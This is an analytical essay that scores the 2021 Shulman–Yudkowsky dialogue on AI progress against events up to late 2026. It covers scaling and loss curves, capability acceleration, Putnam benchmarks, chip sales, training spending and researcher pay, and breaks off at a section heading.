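# The 2021 Shulman and Yudkowsky dialogue on AI progress, scored against events to December 2026

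## What Shulman and Yudkowsky said in 2021, and which claims can be scored

On 21 and 22 September 2021, Carl Shulman and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in a chatroom about how AI would progress to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across nearly all intellectual work. They disagreed about whether AI would add much to the economy before AGI, and whether it would improve smoothly or in sudden jumps. Both thought AGI could end the world, so it mattered a lot how much warning people would get.

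Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI (2021) posted the transcript, *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, on its blog on 4 December as part of a series called the *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*. The dates of the chat come from MIRI's index of the series. Shulman appears in the participant list under the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The other speakers were Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and Rob Bensinger, who edited the series.

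The chat continued a week-old debate between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Christiano had proposed a test in 2018, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year. The current doubling time is about 25 years, or roughly 3% a year, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. So a "slow" takeoff would still be an enormous economic upheaval. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

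Shulman sided with Christiano on progress curves but spoke for himself. When Yudkowsky pressed him on the timing of a boom, he answered, "You may be confusing my views and Paul's." Shulman expected less than a year between broadly human-level AGI and an intelligence explosion, the runaway progress that follows once AI does the work of improving AI. He never adopted the four-year test in the chat, so grading him on it would confuse his views with Christiano's again. Where the two men agreed, their views were not fully independent. Cotra joked that Shulman was the source of all Open Philanthropy's opinions, and Shulman replied that the views on the economy were his own but that Christiano had reached some of the shared points alone.

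### The economy before AGI

Shulman thought that "tons of economic value is likely to leak out" before AGI, because a system that reasons less generally than a person can still bring far more experience to a task than any person could gather. He also expected the effect to accelerate. People have to fit weak AI into a firm and do the parts of the job it can't, while stronger AI can handle more of that work itself.

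He then went through US output industry by industry, looking for places where the law would stop this, and mostly found none. American law already allowed robotic factories, but robots could do only a limited range of tasks cheaply. Warehouses were worth hundreds of billions of dollars and faced little regulation. Software was worth close to half a trillion, and almost nobody regulated how firms write it. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on the machine's advice and so serve more people. Shulman thought "legions of super charismatic AI chatbots" could more than double GDP, even after allowing for Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of industries that machines can't speed up to absorb a growing share of spending. This was a claim about what such chatbots could do, and he gave no date for it.

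Yudkowsky expected "business-as-usual in GDP until shortly before the world ends", and thought GDP might not change course even then. His main reason, which he had given in his earlier debate with Christiano and Cotra, was that world GDP adds up a vast number of products, each of which passes through several stages, so a leap at one stage runs into a bottleneck at the next. He told Shulman that Amazon can't ship ten times as much just because its warehouse costs fall tenfold. Shulman answered that Amazon still had plenty of market share to take. Yudkowsky also thought that a nearly finished technology earns much less than its full value. He called a car that handles 99% of road situations "economically almost worthless", and noted that someone could build a fenced city for such cars but nobody had.

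Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was about Shulman's style of reasoning. He saw Shulman's survey as "an endless list of cheerfully optimistic ingredients" with no instruction on how much disaster to add. As an example, he applied the same style to early 2020 and produced a sensible-sounding forecast that reality would have refuted. In that forecast, the world has many regulators, so some country would surely let firms build mRNA vaccine factories well before the US Food and Drug Administration approved anything. A few countries like Israel would pay high prices for early doses, the results would show that the vaccines worked, and other regulators would follow.

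Shulman replied that pharmaceuticals are in the most regulated tenth of the economy. He added that past growth and AI progress already reflect "a normal rate of insanity and screwups", so a forecast that extends the historical trend includes those mistakes too. He said AI would still be very big after "a historically typical haircut".

The point about pharmaceuticals is the stronger of these replies. As a reader noted beneath the LessWrong copy of *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the vaccine story depends on governments lifting a barrier, and most of Shulman's industries had none. They could still acquire one once AI came close to transforming them. The haircut argument works only if blunders are about as common in AI as in earlier technology, and Yudkowsky had no reason to grant that.

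Shulman's record on the pandemic was mixed. He had lost an even-odds bet on US control of it under Trump, and had won a bet that vaccine approval and deployment would be unprecedentedly fast. Another reader disputed that this speed was unprecedented, because the 1957 influenza vaccine took about five months, compared with eleven in 2020, though 2020 still seems to be the fastest if influenza vaccines are excluded.

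### Jumps, and how far to trust a graph

Shulman could cite data on how often technological progress jumps. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, was last substantially updated in 2020 and covers 38 technological trends, from bridge spans to chess ratings. The researchers extended each trend forward and measured how many years early a new record came. If a measure stands at 600 and rises by two units a year, and an invention takes it to 800 five years later, that is a hundred years of progress in five, or a discontinuity of 95 years. Only ten events clearly put a trend more than a century ahead.

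Nuclear weapons were an extreme case of sudden progress. According to Grace (2020), *Discontinuous progress in history*, explosives went from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power over about a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons then had around 4,500 times its power. Progress in computing looked much steadier. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress at the previous rate. AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the deep learning boom, made no jump that large in image recognition either, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

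Whether this makes large jumps "rare" depends on whether they are counted per trend or per year. About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, but on average a trend had one only about once in a thousand years. AI Impacts also chose trends that looked likely to jump, so both rates are rough upper limits. One of the ten cases fits Yudkowsky's view fairly well, because steady progress in the range and speed of aeroplanes produced a leap in the measure people cared about, the time it took to cross the Atlantic. Aeroplanes improved for years after 1903 without affecting that record because they couldn't fly far enough. In 1919 one made the crossing at about four times the speed of the fastest liner.

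Yudkowsky didn't think bridge lengths had anything to do with AGI. In the chat that followed, also between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra defended the comparison on the grounds that the study measures how often people who are trying hard to improve something find one idea that leaps far ahead. Shulman added that a huge algorithmic leap at the moment of the intelligence explosion would be a "separate, additional miracle". Shulman had previously bet money that DeepMind's program AlphaGo would beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, partly because he had looked at the earlier trend in Go programs and at how much more DeepMind was spending.

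Yudkowsky summed up his attitude as "the graphs are fragile and just break down one day", and he thought their meaning broke down even earlier. His example was Moore's law. Rising processor clock speeds impressed everyone around 2000, and then they stopped rising. People could keep the line steady by changing what they plotted, but he said home computers did not speed up in the 2010s as much as they had in the 1990s.

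He applied this to GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to release. By his figure, GPT-3 had cost $12 million to train. Spending ten times as much, with two years of better algorithms at the rate Shulman quoted (efficiency doubling every 16 months, so a factor of about 2.8), would give GPT-4 close to 30 times the effective computation. Scaling laws, fitted curves that predict a model's error on unseen text from its size, data and computation, then give an expected result. Yudkowsky would "not be terribly surprised" if benchmark scores rose as predicted and GPT-4 still seemed little smarter to talk to. Shulman said people's impressions had tracked the benchmarks well so far, and he expected that to continue. He did not expect the curves to hold forever. They had held over eight or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so he was confident about the next couple but not about ten more.

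### The search for a bet

Yudkowsky asked Shulman what would make him say "oh no I'm in the Eliezerverse", the chat's nickname for the world as Yudkowsky saw it. Shulman named "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming/Putnam problems", meaning sudden, lasting changes in the progress curves. The Putnam is a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. Shulman added that the kinks had to come from a local discovery with much more impact than the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models, and not from bigger inputs.

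Yudkowsky agreed that such kinks were much more likely on his view, and he doubted that they needed anything much bigger than a Transformer. He thought they would become more likely as the end approached, but he would not predict them for "the next 3 years specifically". A kink would therefore be strong evidence against Shulman's view, while three smooth years would be almost no evidence against Yudkowsky's.

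Shah thought no bet could resolve in time. As he understood Yudkowsky, there is one underlying ability, something like general cognition, which goes from absent to human-level or above without intermediate stages. Until that happens, both sides predict much the same world. One LessWrong reader objected that Yudkowsky also expected somewhat more trends to break along the way, so his view makes weaker predictions that people can test early, and the exchange about kinks supports this objection.

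Yudkowsky had predicted that somebody would train a useless model with ten trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) for the headline, using a method that saves computation by running only part of the network at a time. Cotra answered that such models follow different scaling laws, and asked whether he would bet that a ten-trillion-parameter model of the GPT kind would do worse than the scaling curves predicted. He didn't take it up. In the following chat she proposed choosing a basket of benchmarks and betting on how many would break upward from their trends within two or three years. Yudkowsky liked the idea in principle but doubted they could agree on terms, since he and Christiano would both look at the same past data and make similar forecasts.

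Yudkowsky already had one dated bet, with the economist Bryan Caplan, on the world ending by 2030. Bensinger pointed out that Yudkowsky had described it in 2017 as something of a joke, because the most he thought he could reasonably ask to gain from a bet was for the world to last until 2030. Cotra replied that this made his timing predictions look stronger, since the joke seemed to be that he expected the end even sooner.

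Christiano came closest to giving real odds, with a one in three chance that a machine would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky thought this order of events fit his view better than Christiano's, mainly because he doubted growth would reach that rate before the world ended. He put the chance of the proof itself at 65% if timelines were long and 40% if they were about five years. They made no bet, and Shulman gave no odds.

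### Scoring the claims

Without bets, a fair score has to rest on how differently the two men expected things to go. In the form of Bayes' rule:

odds on Shulman's view afterwards = odds before × (probability of the outcome on Shulman's view ÷ probability on Yudkowsky's view)

Shulman predicted enormous growth in chip use. Yudkowsky found this plausible too, partly because it was already happening and partly because he could imagine huge chip use in a world that "stays economically sad". Neither gave a number, but if Shulman put the chance of growth at 95% and Yudkowsky at 85%, growth would multiply the odds on Shulman's view by only 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.1. If a kink of the sort Shulman described had a 5% chance on his view and 25% on Yudkowsky's, its arrival would multiply the odds on Yudkowsky's view by five, while its absence would multiply the odds on Shulman's by less than 1.3.

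Yudkowsky similarly warned that someone who bets on a trend continuing gains a few points each time it does, then loses more than all those points when it stops. He also worried that people would make "obvious" adjustments to a forecast after the fact. To hold both men to what they wrote, the table uses their own words from the September chat.

| Subject | Speaker and wording | Would count for | Would count against | Power to separate the two |
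|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in conversation | Yudkowsky, on what would not much surprise him: GPT-4 "does not seem very much smarter than GPT-3" | Scores rise, users notice little | Users find it plainly smarter | Moderate; he only declined to be surprised |
| Life of scaling trends | Shulman: "pretty confident of the next couple" of orders of magnitude | Loss stays on the curve over a further hundredfold | The curve fails within that range | Low at first, higher further out |
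| Kinks | Shulman, on the sign of Yudkowsky's world: "huge kinks in loss graphs" | A sudden break from one local discovery | Steady gains, or gains that bigger inputs explain | High if a kink comes, low if not |
| Chip use | Shulman: "going to keep growing at enormous rates" | Years of fast growth that pays for the buyers | A plateau, or buyers who lose money | Low |
| Spending on models | Shulman: "increasing spending on model size" | Costs keep rising, more slowly than in the early years | Spending stalls | Low; Yudkowsky later conceded a little to Christiano above $50 billion per model |
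| Pay | Yudkowsky, on $20 million base salaries: "a narrower prediction of the Paulverse" | Ordinary good engineers earn this | Only stars do | Moderate, but with no date |
| Parameter counts | Yudkowsky: "not very impressed by 10T param models per se" | Huge models with little new ability | Ability follows size in models of one design | Moderate |
| Value before AGI | Shulman: "tons of economic value is likely to leak out" | Large gains from AI short of AGI | AI stays marginal until AGI | Moderate; Yudkowsky allowed some |
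| GDP | Yudkowsky: "business-as-usual in GDP until shortly before the world ends" | Ordinary growth right up to AGI | Growth breaks upward years earlier | High, once AGI has a date |
| Regulation | Shulman: "I do not buy" that it "strangles all big GDP boosts" | AI spreads widely where the law is light | The law keeps capable AI idle across most industries | High |
| Where value lands | Yudkowsky: profitable uses could "hover around on the economic fringes" | Companions and entertainment dominate | Software, logistics and sales dominate | Moderate; he called it possible |
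| From AGI to explosion | Shulman: "in less than a year" | An explosion within a year of AGI | Years of human-level AI without one | Very low; Yudkowsky expected speed too |

The GDP row is hard to interpret. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* argues that AI could improve steadily while it remains a small part of the economy, then dominate output within a few years. In that case, flat GDP would fit Yudkowsky's growth forecast without supporting his belief in jumps. It would not refute Shulman either until we know how close AGI was, because he expected AI's economic effect to accelerate as AGI approached.

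## Model measurements: did AI progress jump?

Shulman and Yudkowsky came closest to a numerical test when they discussed GPT-4. They settled on an estimate that it would have about 30 times the effective computation of GPT-3. Yudkowsky had first estimated 40 times, because he assumed that by May 2022 better algorithms and lower costs would let each dollar buy four times as much effective computation. Shulman projected from OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, under which a language model's loss, its average error in predicting text, is roughly proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. Thirty times the computation should therefore cut the loss by about 16%. That figure does not show how much smarter the model would seem, and Yudkowsky doubted that this could be inferred from it.

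OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, ten months after the date in Yudkowsky's calculation. OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the training run, but the research group Epoch AI estimates that it used about 2 × 10^25 operations, compared with 3 × 10^23 for GPT-3. That is nearly 70 times as much, without counting any improvements in algorithms, so GPT-4 was a bigger step than either man had assumed, and the test was easier for Shulman than for Yudkowsky. OpenAI also reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. Shulman had been confident that the curves would hold for another couple of orders of magnitude, and GPT-4 covered most of that range.

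Users did find GPT-4 smarter. On a simulated bar exam it scored around the top tenth of candidates, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom tenth. When OpenAI showed people both models' answers to about 5,000 prompts, they preferred GPT-4's 70% of the time. Yudkowsky's remark was partly right, since OpenAI wrote at the launch that the difference from GPT-3.5 could be subtle in casual conversation and was clearer on harder tasks. But he was comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3, which often failed to follow simple instructions, and few people thought GPT-4 was only slightly smarter than GPT-3.

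GPT-4 did not disappoint, but this favors Shulman only slightly, because Yudkowsky had said only that a disappointing GPT-4 would not terribly surprise him. If Yudkowsky gave disappointment a 25% chance and Shulman gave it 10%, the result multiplies the odds on Shulman's view by 0.9 ÷ 0.75, or 1.2.

### Loss stalled while abilities rose

Yudkowsky thought the trend was more likely to break somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-6 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI reached GPT-6 in 2026. That November, its chief scientist released loss figures for the company's base models, which have learned only to predict text, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the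 average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over every token (a word or piece of a word) in the test text, and lower is better.

OpenAI used a fixed sample of its own code as the test text. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. This means the typical probability the models gave to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

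For most of that time the loss hardly changed. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Raschka takes the same chart as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued, but that conclusion depends on GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, and on the models of 2026.

Abilities rose a great deal in those three years. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that has learned to work through long chains of steps before it answers. The two had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. For scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, released fourteen months apart, score about 130 and 150. Most of o3's gain came from reinforcement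 learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on this stage.

Yudkowsky had said that graphs lose their meaning before their trends break. He was right that the link between a number and real ability is fragile. OpenAI's models got much smarter between 2023 and 2025, but their loss stalled, so anyone who judged them by loss alone would have thought progress had nearly stopped. Yudkowsky had feared the reverse, and in his example the scores kept improving while the model seemed no smarter.

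Shulman's answer in 2021 was about a different link, between benchmark scores and people's impressions, and that link held up much better. He also expected some bends in the curves, for instance once models had extracted almost all the information in each character of text. That can't explain this stall, because the loss later fell far below GPT-4's.

When OpenAI released the figures, Yudkowsky commented that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted" which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This is a fair criticism of scaling laws, since nobody could have worked out GPT-4's bar exam result from a 16% fall in loss. It applies less to Shulman, who had also relied on benchmark trends.

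### The break in February 2026

Shulman had named "huge kinks in loss graphs on automated programming" as a sign that he was in Yudkowsky's world, and a chart of loss on OpenAI's code is close to what he described. Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the 2021 chat, now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical chance given to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now puts the speed-up at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

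There was a kink, but the sevenfold figure makes it look more unusual than it was. The drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was about 0.08, roughly the total drop that the first line gives for the whole period up to February 2026. The loss of OpenAI's models fell quickly, stalled for nearly three years and then fell quickly again, so a single line through the early part makes the old pace look slow and steady.

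Some of the pattern may come from the measurement itself. The philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that this explains the pattern, but points out that OpenAI changed how it cuts text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so without a correction the later models would look worse than they were, and part of the stall would not be real. Correcting for this would shrink the break but not remove the fall during 2026. A change in the training data could matter too, because a model that sees more code will improve faster on a code test than at other things.

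In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats OpenAI's recovery from a long failure as the default explanation. After struggling for two years to scale up pretraining, OpenAI finished a model nicknamed Spud around March 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then apply that backlog of ordinary improvements to larger computers that it had not yet fully used. The five or six months from Spud to GPT-6.2 would leave time for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three or four months. gw doesn't claim to be certain of this explanation.

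More computation and better algorithms are both part of that account, and OpenAI's chart doesn't separate their effects because it plots loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the same figures plotted against computation. If the new models lie on the old curve, OpenAI only used bigger inputs, which Shulman had excluded from his test. Under a scaling law, steady growth in computation makes loss fall by less each year, so a faster fall means computation grew faster, the methods improved, or both.

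AI may have helped with the research. But Pachocki wrote that an avalanche of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, so he seems to expect AI's largest effect on research to come later. Even if AI did cause the break, that would hardly favour Yudkowsky, because Shulman also expected AI to speed up AI research.

Anthropic's figures fit the recovery story fairly well. On 4 December 2026 Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, and the loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference is that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test texts, so their loss levels can't be compared, but if much of OpenAI's break was catching up, we would expect a weaker break at Anthropic, which had not stalled.

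The broader capability indexes, ECI and METR's own version, show no matching break. METR tentatively explains, also in Techkoll, that models differ in how well they use a longer answer. Benchmarks reward this skill, and a model can improve at it while its loss stays the same. However, the missing break is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it looks. dprkay (2026) suggests in *dprkay's Shortform* that such indexes may tend to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models.

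### The earlier speed-up from reasoning models

The capability indexes had already started rising faster in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) covers four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a fixed date. It then fitted each curve only to earlier models and checked how well it predicted the next six months.

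On three of the four measures, the best fit overall was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the rest. But several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so the evidence is stronger for faster progress than for a sudden break.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to write working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent training has not aimed at. It also had only about a year of earlier results for comparison. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best.

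METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes half the time. It used to double every seven months, which is growth of about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold a year. That rate looks reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long people take and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

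Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks. A tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models' horizons passed through much of the easier range around 2024, which may exaggerate the speed-up at that point, but the models kept improving quickly on longer tasks.

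In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

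The industry's acceleration also looks less sudden when one considers each company separately. In a late-2026 addition to the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) pointed out that OpenAI's progress on ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. These doublings happened at different companies, so progress at the leading edge did not become four times as fast. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning and that Anthropic got it later.

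This suggests that the speed-up came partly from more training. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* describes it as reinforcement learning catching up with pretraining in scale, which would push the long-term trend forward by less than a year if the speed-up stopped there. But the speed-up also required someone to discover how to make the extra training useful.

### Putnam problems and the size of the discovery

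Scores on Shulman's other example, the Putnam, rose very fast. In 2024 the first systems to attempt PutnamBench, a collection of more than 600 past problems in a form that a computer can check, solved only a handful. DeepSeek's prover solved 49 in April 2025, and ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved more than half by that July. In December AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom, solved all 12 problems on the 2025 exam, eight of them within the time limit. A new version of Seed-Prover solved 11 of the 12 within nine hours.

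A rise like this doesn't require a jump in ability. In the statistical model that Epoch AI uses for its mathematics index, the probability of solving a problem is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(ability − difficulty)))

where *a* says how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. With *a* set to 1, a model three units below a problem's difficulty solves it 5% of the time, and a model three units above solves it 95% of the time. If many Putnam problems are about equally hard for AI, steady improvement will carry a model from almost none of them to almost all of them quite quickly.

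Christiano and Yudkowsky, without Shulman, had bet on whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the probability below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. This favours Yudkowsky, who had given that outcome at least twice the probability Christiano did.

Shulman's test also required a local discovery much bigger than the Transformer, and nothing clearly qualifies. Reasoning models are the best candidate, but Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that on some benchmarks they were about as large an improvement as the Transformer, not a much bigger one. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek published a working method for training one four months later. The Putnam results also came from several companies, so no single group was far ahead for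 long.

Yudkowsky never accepted that condition, and on his version of the test the speed-up of 2024 and the break of 2026 both count in his favour. But they are weaker evidence than the rarer kind of kink Shulman described, because his picture of normal progress already included improvements as large as the Transformer. If a bend of this size had a 50% chance on Yudkowsky's view and 30% on Shulman's, it would multiply the odds in favour of Yudkowsky's view by about 1.7, compared with five for the rarer kink. The two bends may also share a cause in how companies scaled up their training, so counting them as two independent successes would be a mistake.

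Yudkowsky earns little extra credit for the timing. He had declined to predict kinks within three years, and OpenAI released o1 nine days before the three years were up.

### From AGI to an intelligence explosion

Both men expected an intelligence explosion soon after AGI, so even a clear result would not show which of them was right. The closest evidence so far is about how much AI already speeds up the work of improving AI.

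METR had inside access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff involved thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

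Even if Anthropic's progress did double in speed, AI need not be the main reason. nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic got its boost from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did, which would produce a similar change. dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that the points also fitted well with a one-off jump from Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but two of the eleven Anthropic researchers it quoted mentioned hiring, and one considered it the biggest factor.

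METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a more direct test. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using one of two randomly assigned Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot on one narrow task. It measured the gain over an older model, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

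## Market and national statistics: did value arrive before AGI?

Shulman expected the use of AI chips to "keep growing at enormous rates" and buyers to get more out of the chips than they paid for them. Sales figures are enough to settle the first prediction. The second is much harder to check because buyers are still spending and most of the returns, if they come, are in the future.

### Chips and computing power

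Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips. It sold $2.94 billion of data-centre products in the quarter when the chat took place (Nvidia, 2021). In the same quarter of 2026 it sold $107.6 billion, 37 times as much, so sales slightly more than doubled each year on average.

| Quarter ending in October | Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $2.94 billion | +55% |
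| 2022 | $3.83 billion | +31% |
| 2023 | $14.51 billion | +279% |
| 2024 | about $30.8 billion | +112% |
| 2025 | $51.2 billion | +66% |
| 2026 | $107.6 billion | +110% |

The 2024 figure is derived from the growth Nvidia reported a year later. The forecast looked less impressive in late 2022. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's Q3 sales drop to $5.93 billion* reports that data-centre sales had grown by only 1% since the previous quarter. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and within a year data-centre sales had almost quadrupled.

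Shulman also pointed out that the stock market valued Nvidia at more than twice Intel, a price that only "more crazy growth" could justify. Nvidia was worth about $4 trillion on 23 November 2026, according to *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026). Intel's shares traded at about $58 earlier that month, according to *Intel (NASDAQ:INTC) Stock Falls 3.8%* (Garza, 2026). The profit and earnings per share in *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (Xinhua, 2026) imply roughly 5.5 billion shares, so Intel was worth about $320 billion and Nvidia about twelve times as much. The exact ratio means little because Nvidia gained almost $1 trillion of that value in one day, when its board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, but the ratio was already about nine to one at the previous close.

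Sales can also rise because prices do, so it helps to count computing power directly. Epoch AI converts different chips into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that began shipping in 2022. On this measure, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. Capacity had passed 15 million H100 equivalents by January 2026, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power they need at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. These are estimates from financial reports and analysts' figures, but only a very large error would change the verdict.

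Shulman was right about chip use. He earns little for it against Yudkowsky, who had also found the forecast plausible.

### Spending on models

Shulman expected spending on model size to keep rising too, though more slowly than when a model cost under $1 million. It has kept rising. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that training costs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. The computation used to train leading language models has grown faster, because each dollar has bought more of it. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six.

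The slowdown is less certain. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) found that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than tenfold growth a year. Fivefold growth would be a clear slowdown from that. But *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) used a larger set of models and found a doubling time of about six months for the 2010s, or fourfold growth a year, which would mean that growth in computation did not slow. Shulman was talking about cost, and nobody has good enough records from the years when training was cheap to say how fast that grew.

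The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, which Amazon built for Anthropic, has a capital cost of about $35 billion. That is less than the $50 billion per model at which Yudkowsky was willing to concede something to Christiano, and the cost of a data centre is spread over the many models it serves.

### The ten-trillion-parameter model

Yudkowsky guessed that somebody would train a useless model with ten trillion parameters for the headline, "if indeed that hasn't happened already". Alibaba published one in October 2021, a few weeks after the chat and two months before MIRI posted the transcript.

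Lin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *M6-10T*, describe a mixture-of-experts model, the computation-saving kind that Yudkowsky had in mind, with many sub-networks called experts. It has 48 layers with 10,240 experts in each, and the main weights of one expert form two grids of 1,024 by 9,984 numbers. The total is

48 × 10,240 × 2 × 1,024 × 9,984 ≈ 10.05 trillion

Alibaba trained M6-10T in about ten days on 512 chips. By the paper's estimate, training GPT-3 would take a single chip around 300 years. M6-10T used less than a twentieth of that chip time, with 57 times as many parameters. To save memory, the researchers first trained a version in which all the layers shared one set of weights, then gave each layer its own copy and continued training.

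The model learned more from each sample of text than Alibaba's earlier one-trillion-parameter model did. But the researchers tested the method on practical tasks, such as summarising articles, only with a much smaller version, and left open whether the full model would do better at them. Yudkowsky's guess was very good, though "useless" is a little harsh for what was mainly an experiment in cheap training.

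But it is weak evidence about which man was right. Shulman had already said that his scaling forecasts did not cover a switch to this design with far fewer resources. Cotra offered a bet about a ten-trillion-parameter GPT-style model, but nobody outside the leading American companies can settle it because those companies no longer publish parameter counts.

### Researchers' pay

Christiano's view seemed to imply that AI researchers would become extremely well paid before the end. Yudkowsky answered that "the best/luckiest people" were already paid that well, and that only $20 million base salaries for ordinary good engineers would count.

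Some researchers now earn far more than that. In 2025 Meta offered one 24-year-old about $250 million over four years, according to The New York Times. Such packages are mostly shares and go to few people, so the average is a better guide to what ordinary engineers earn. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025. That is extraordinary compared with any earlier start-up, but it is less than a tenth of Yudkowsky's figure and isn't base salary. The sign he named has not appeared, though it still could, because his prediction had no date.

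### Have the buyers gained?

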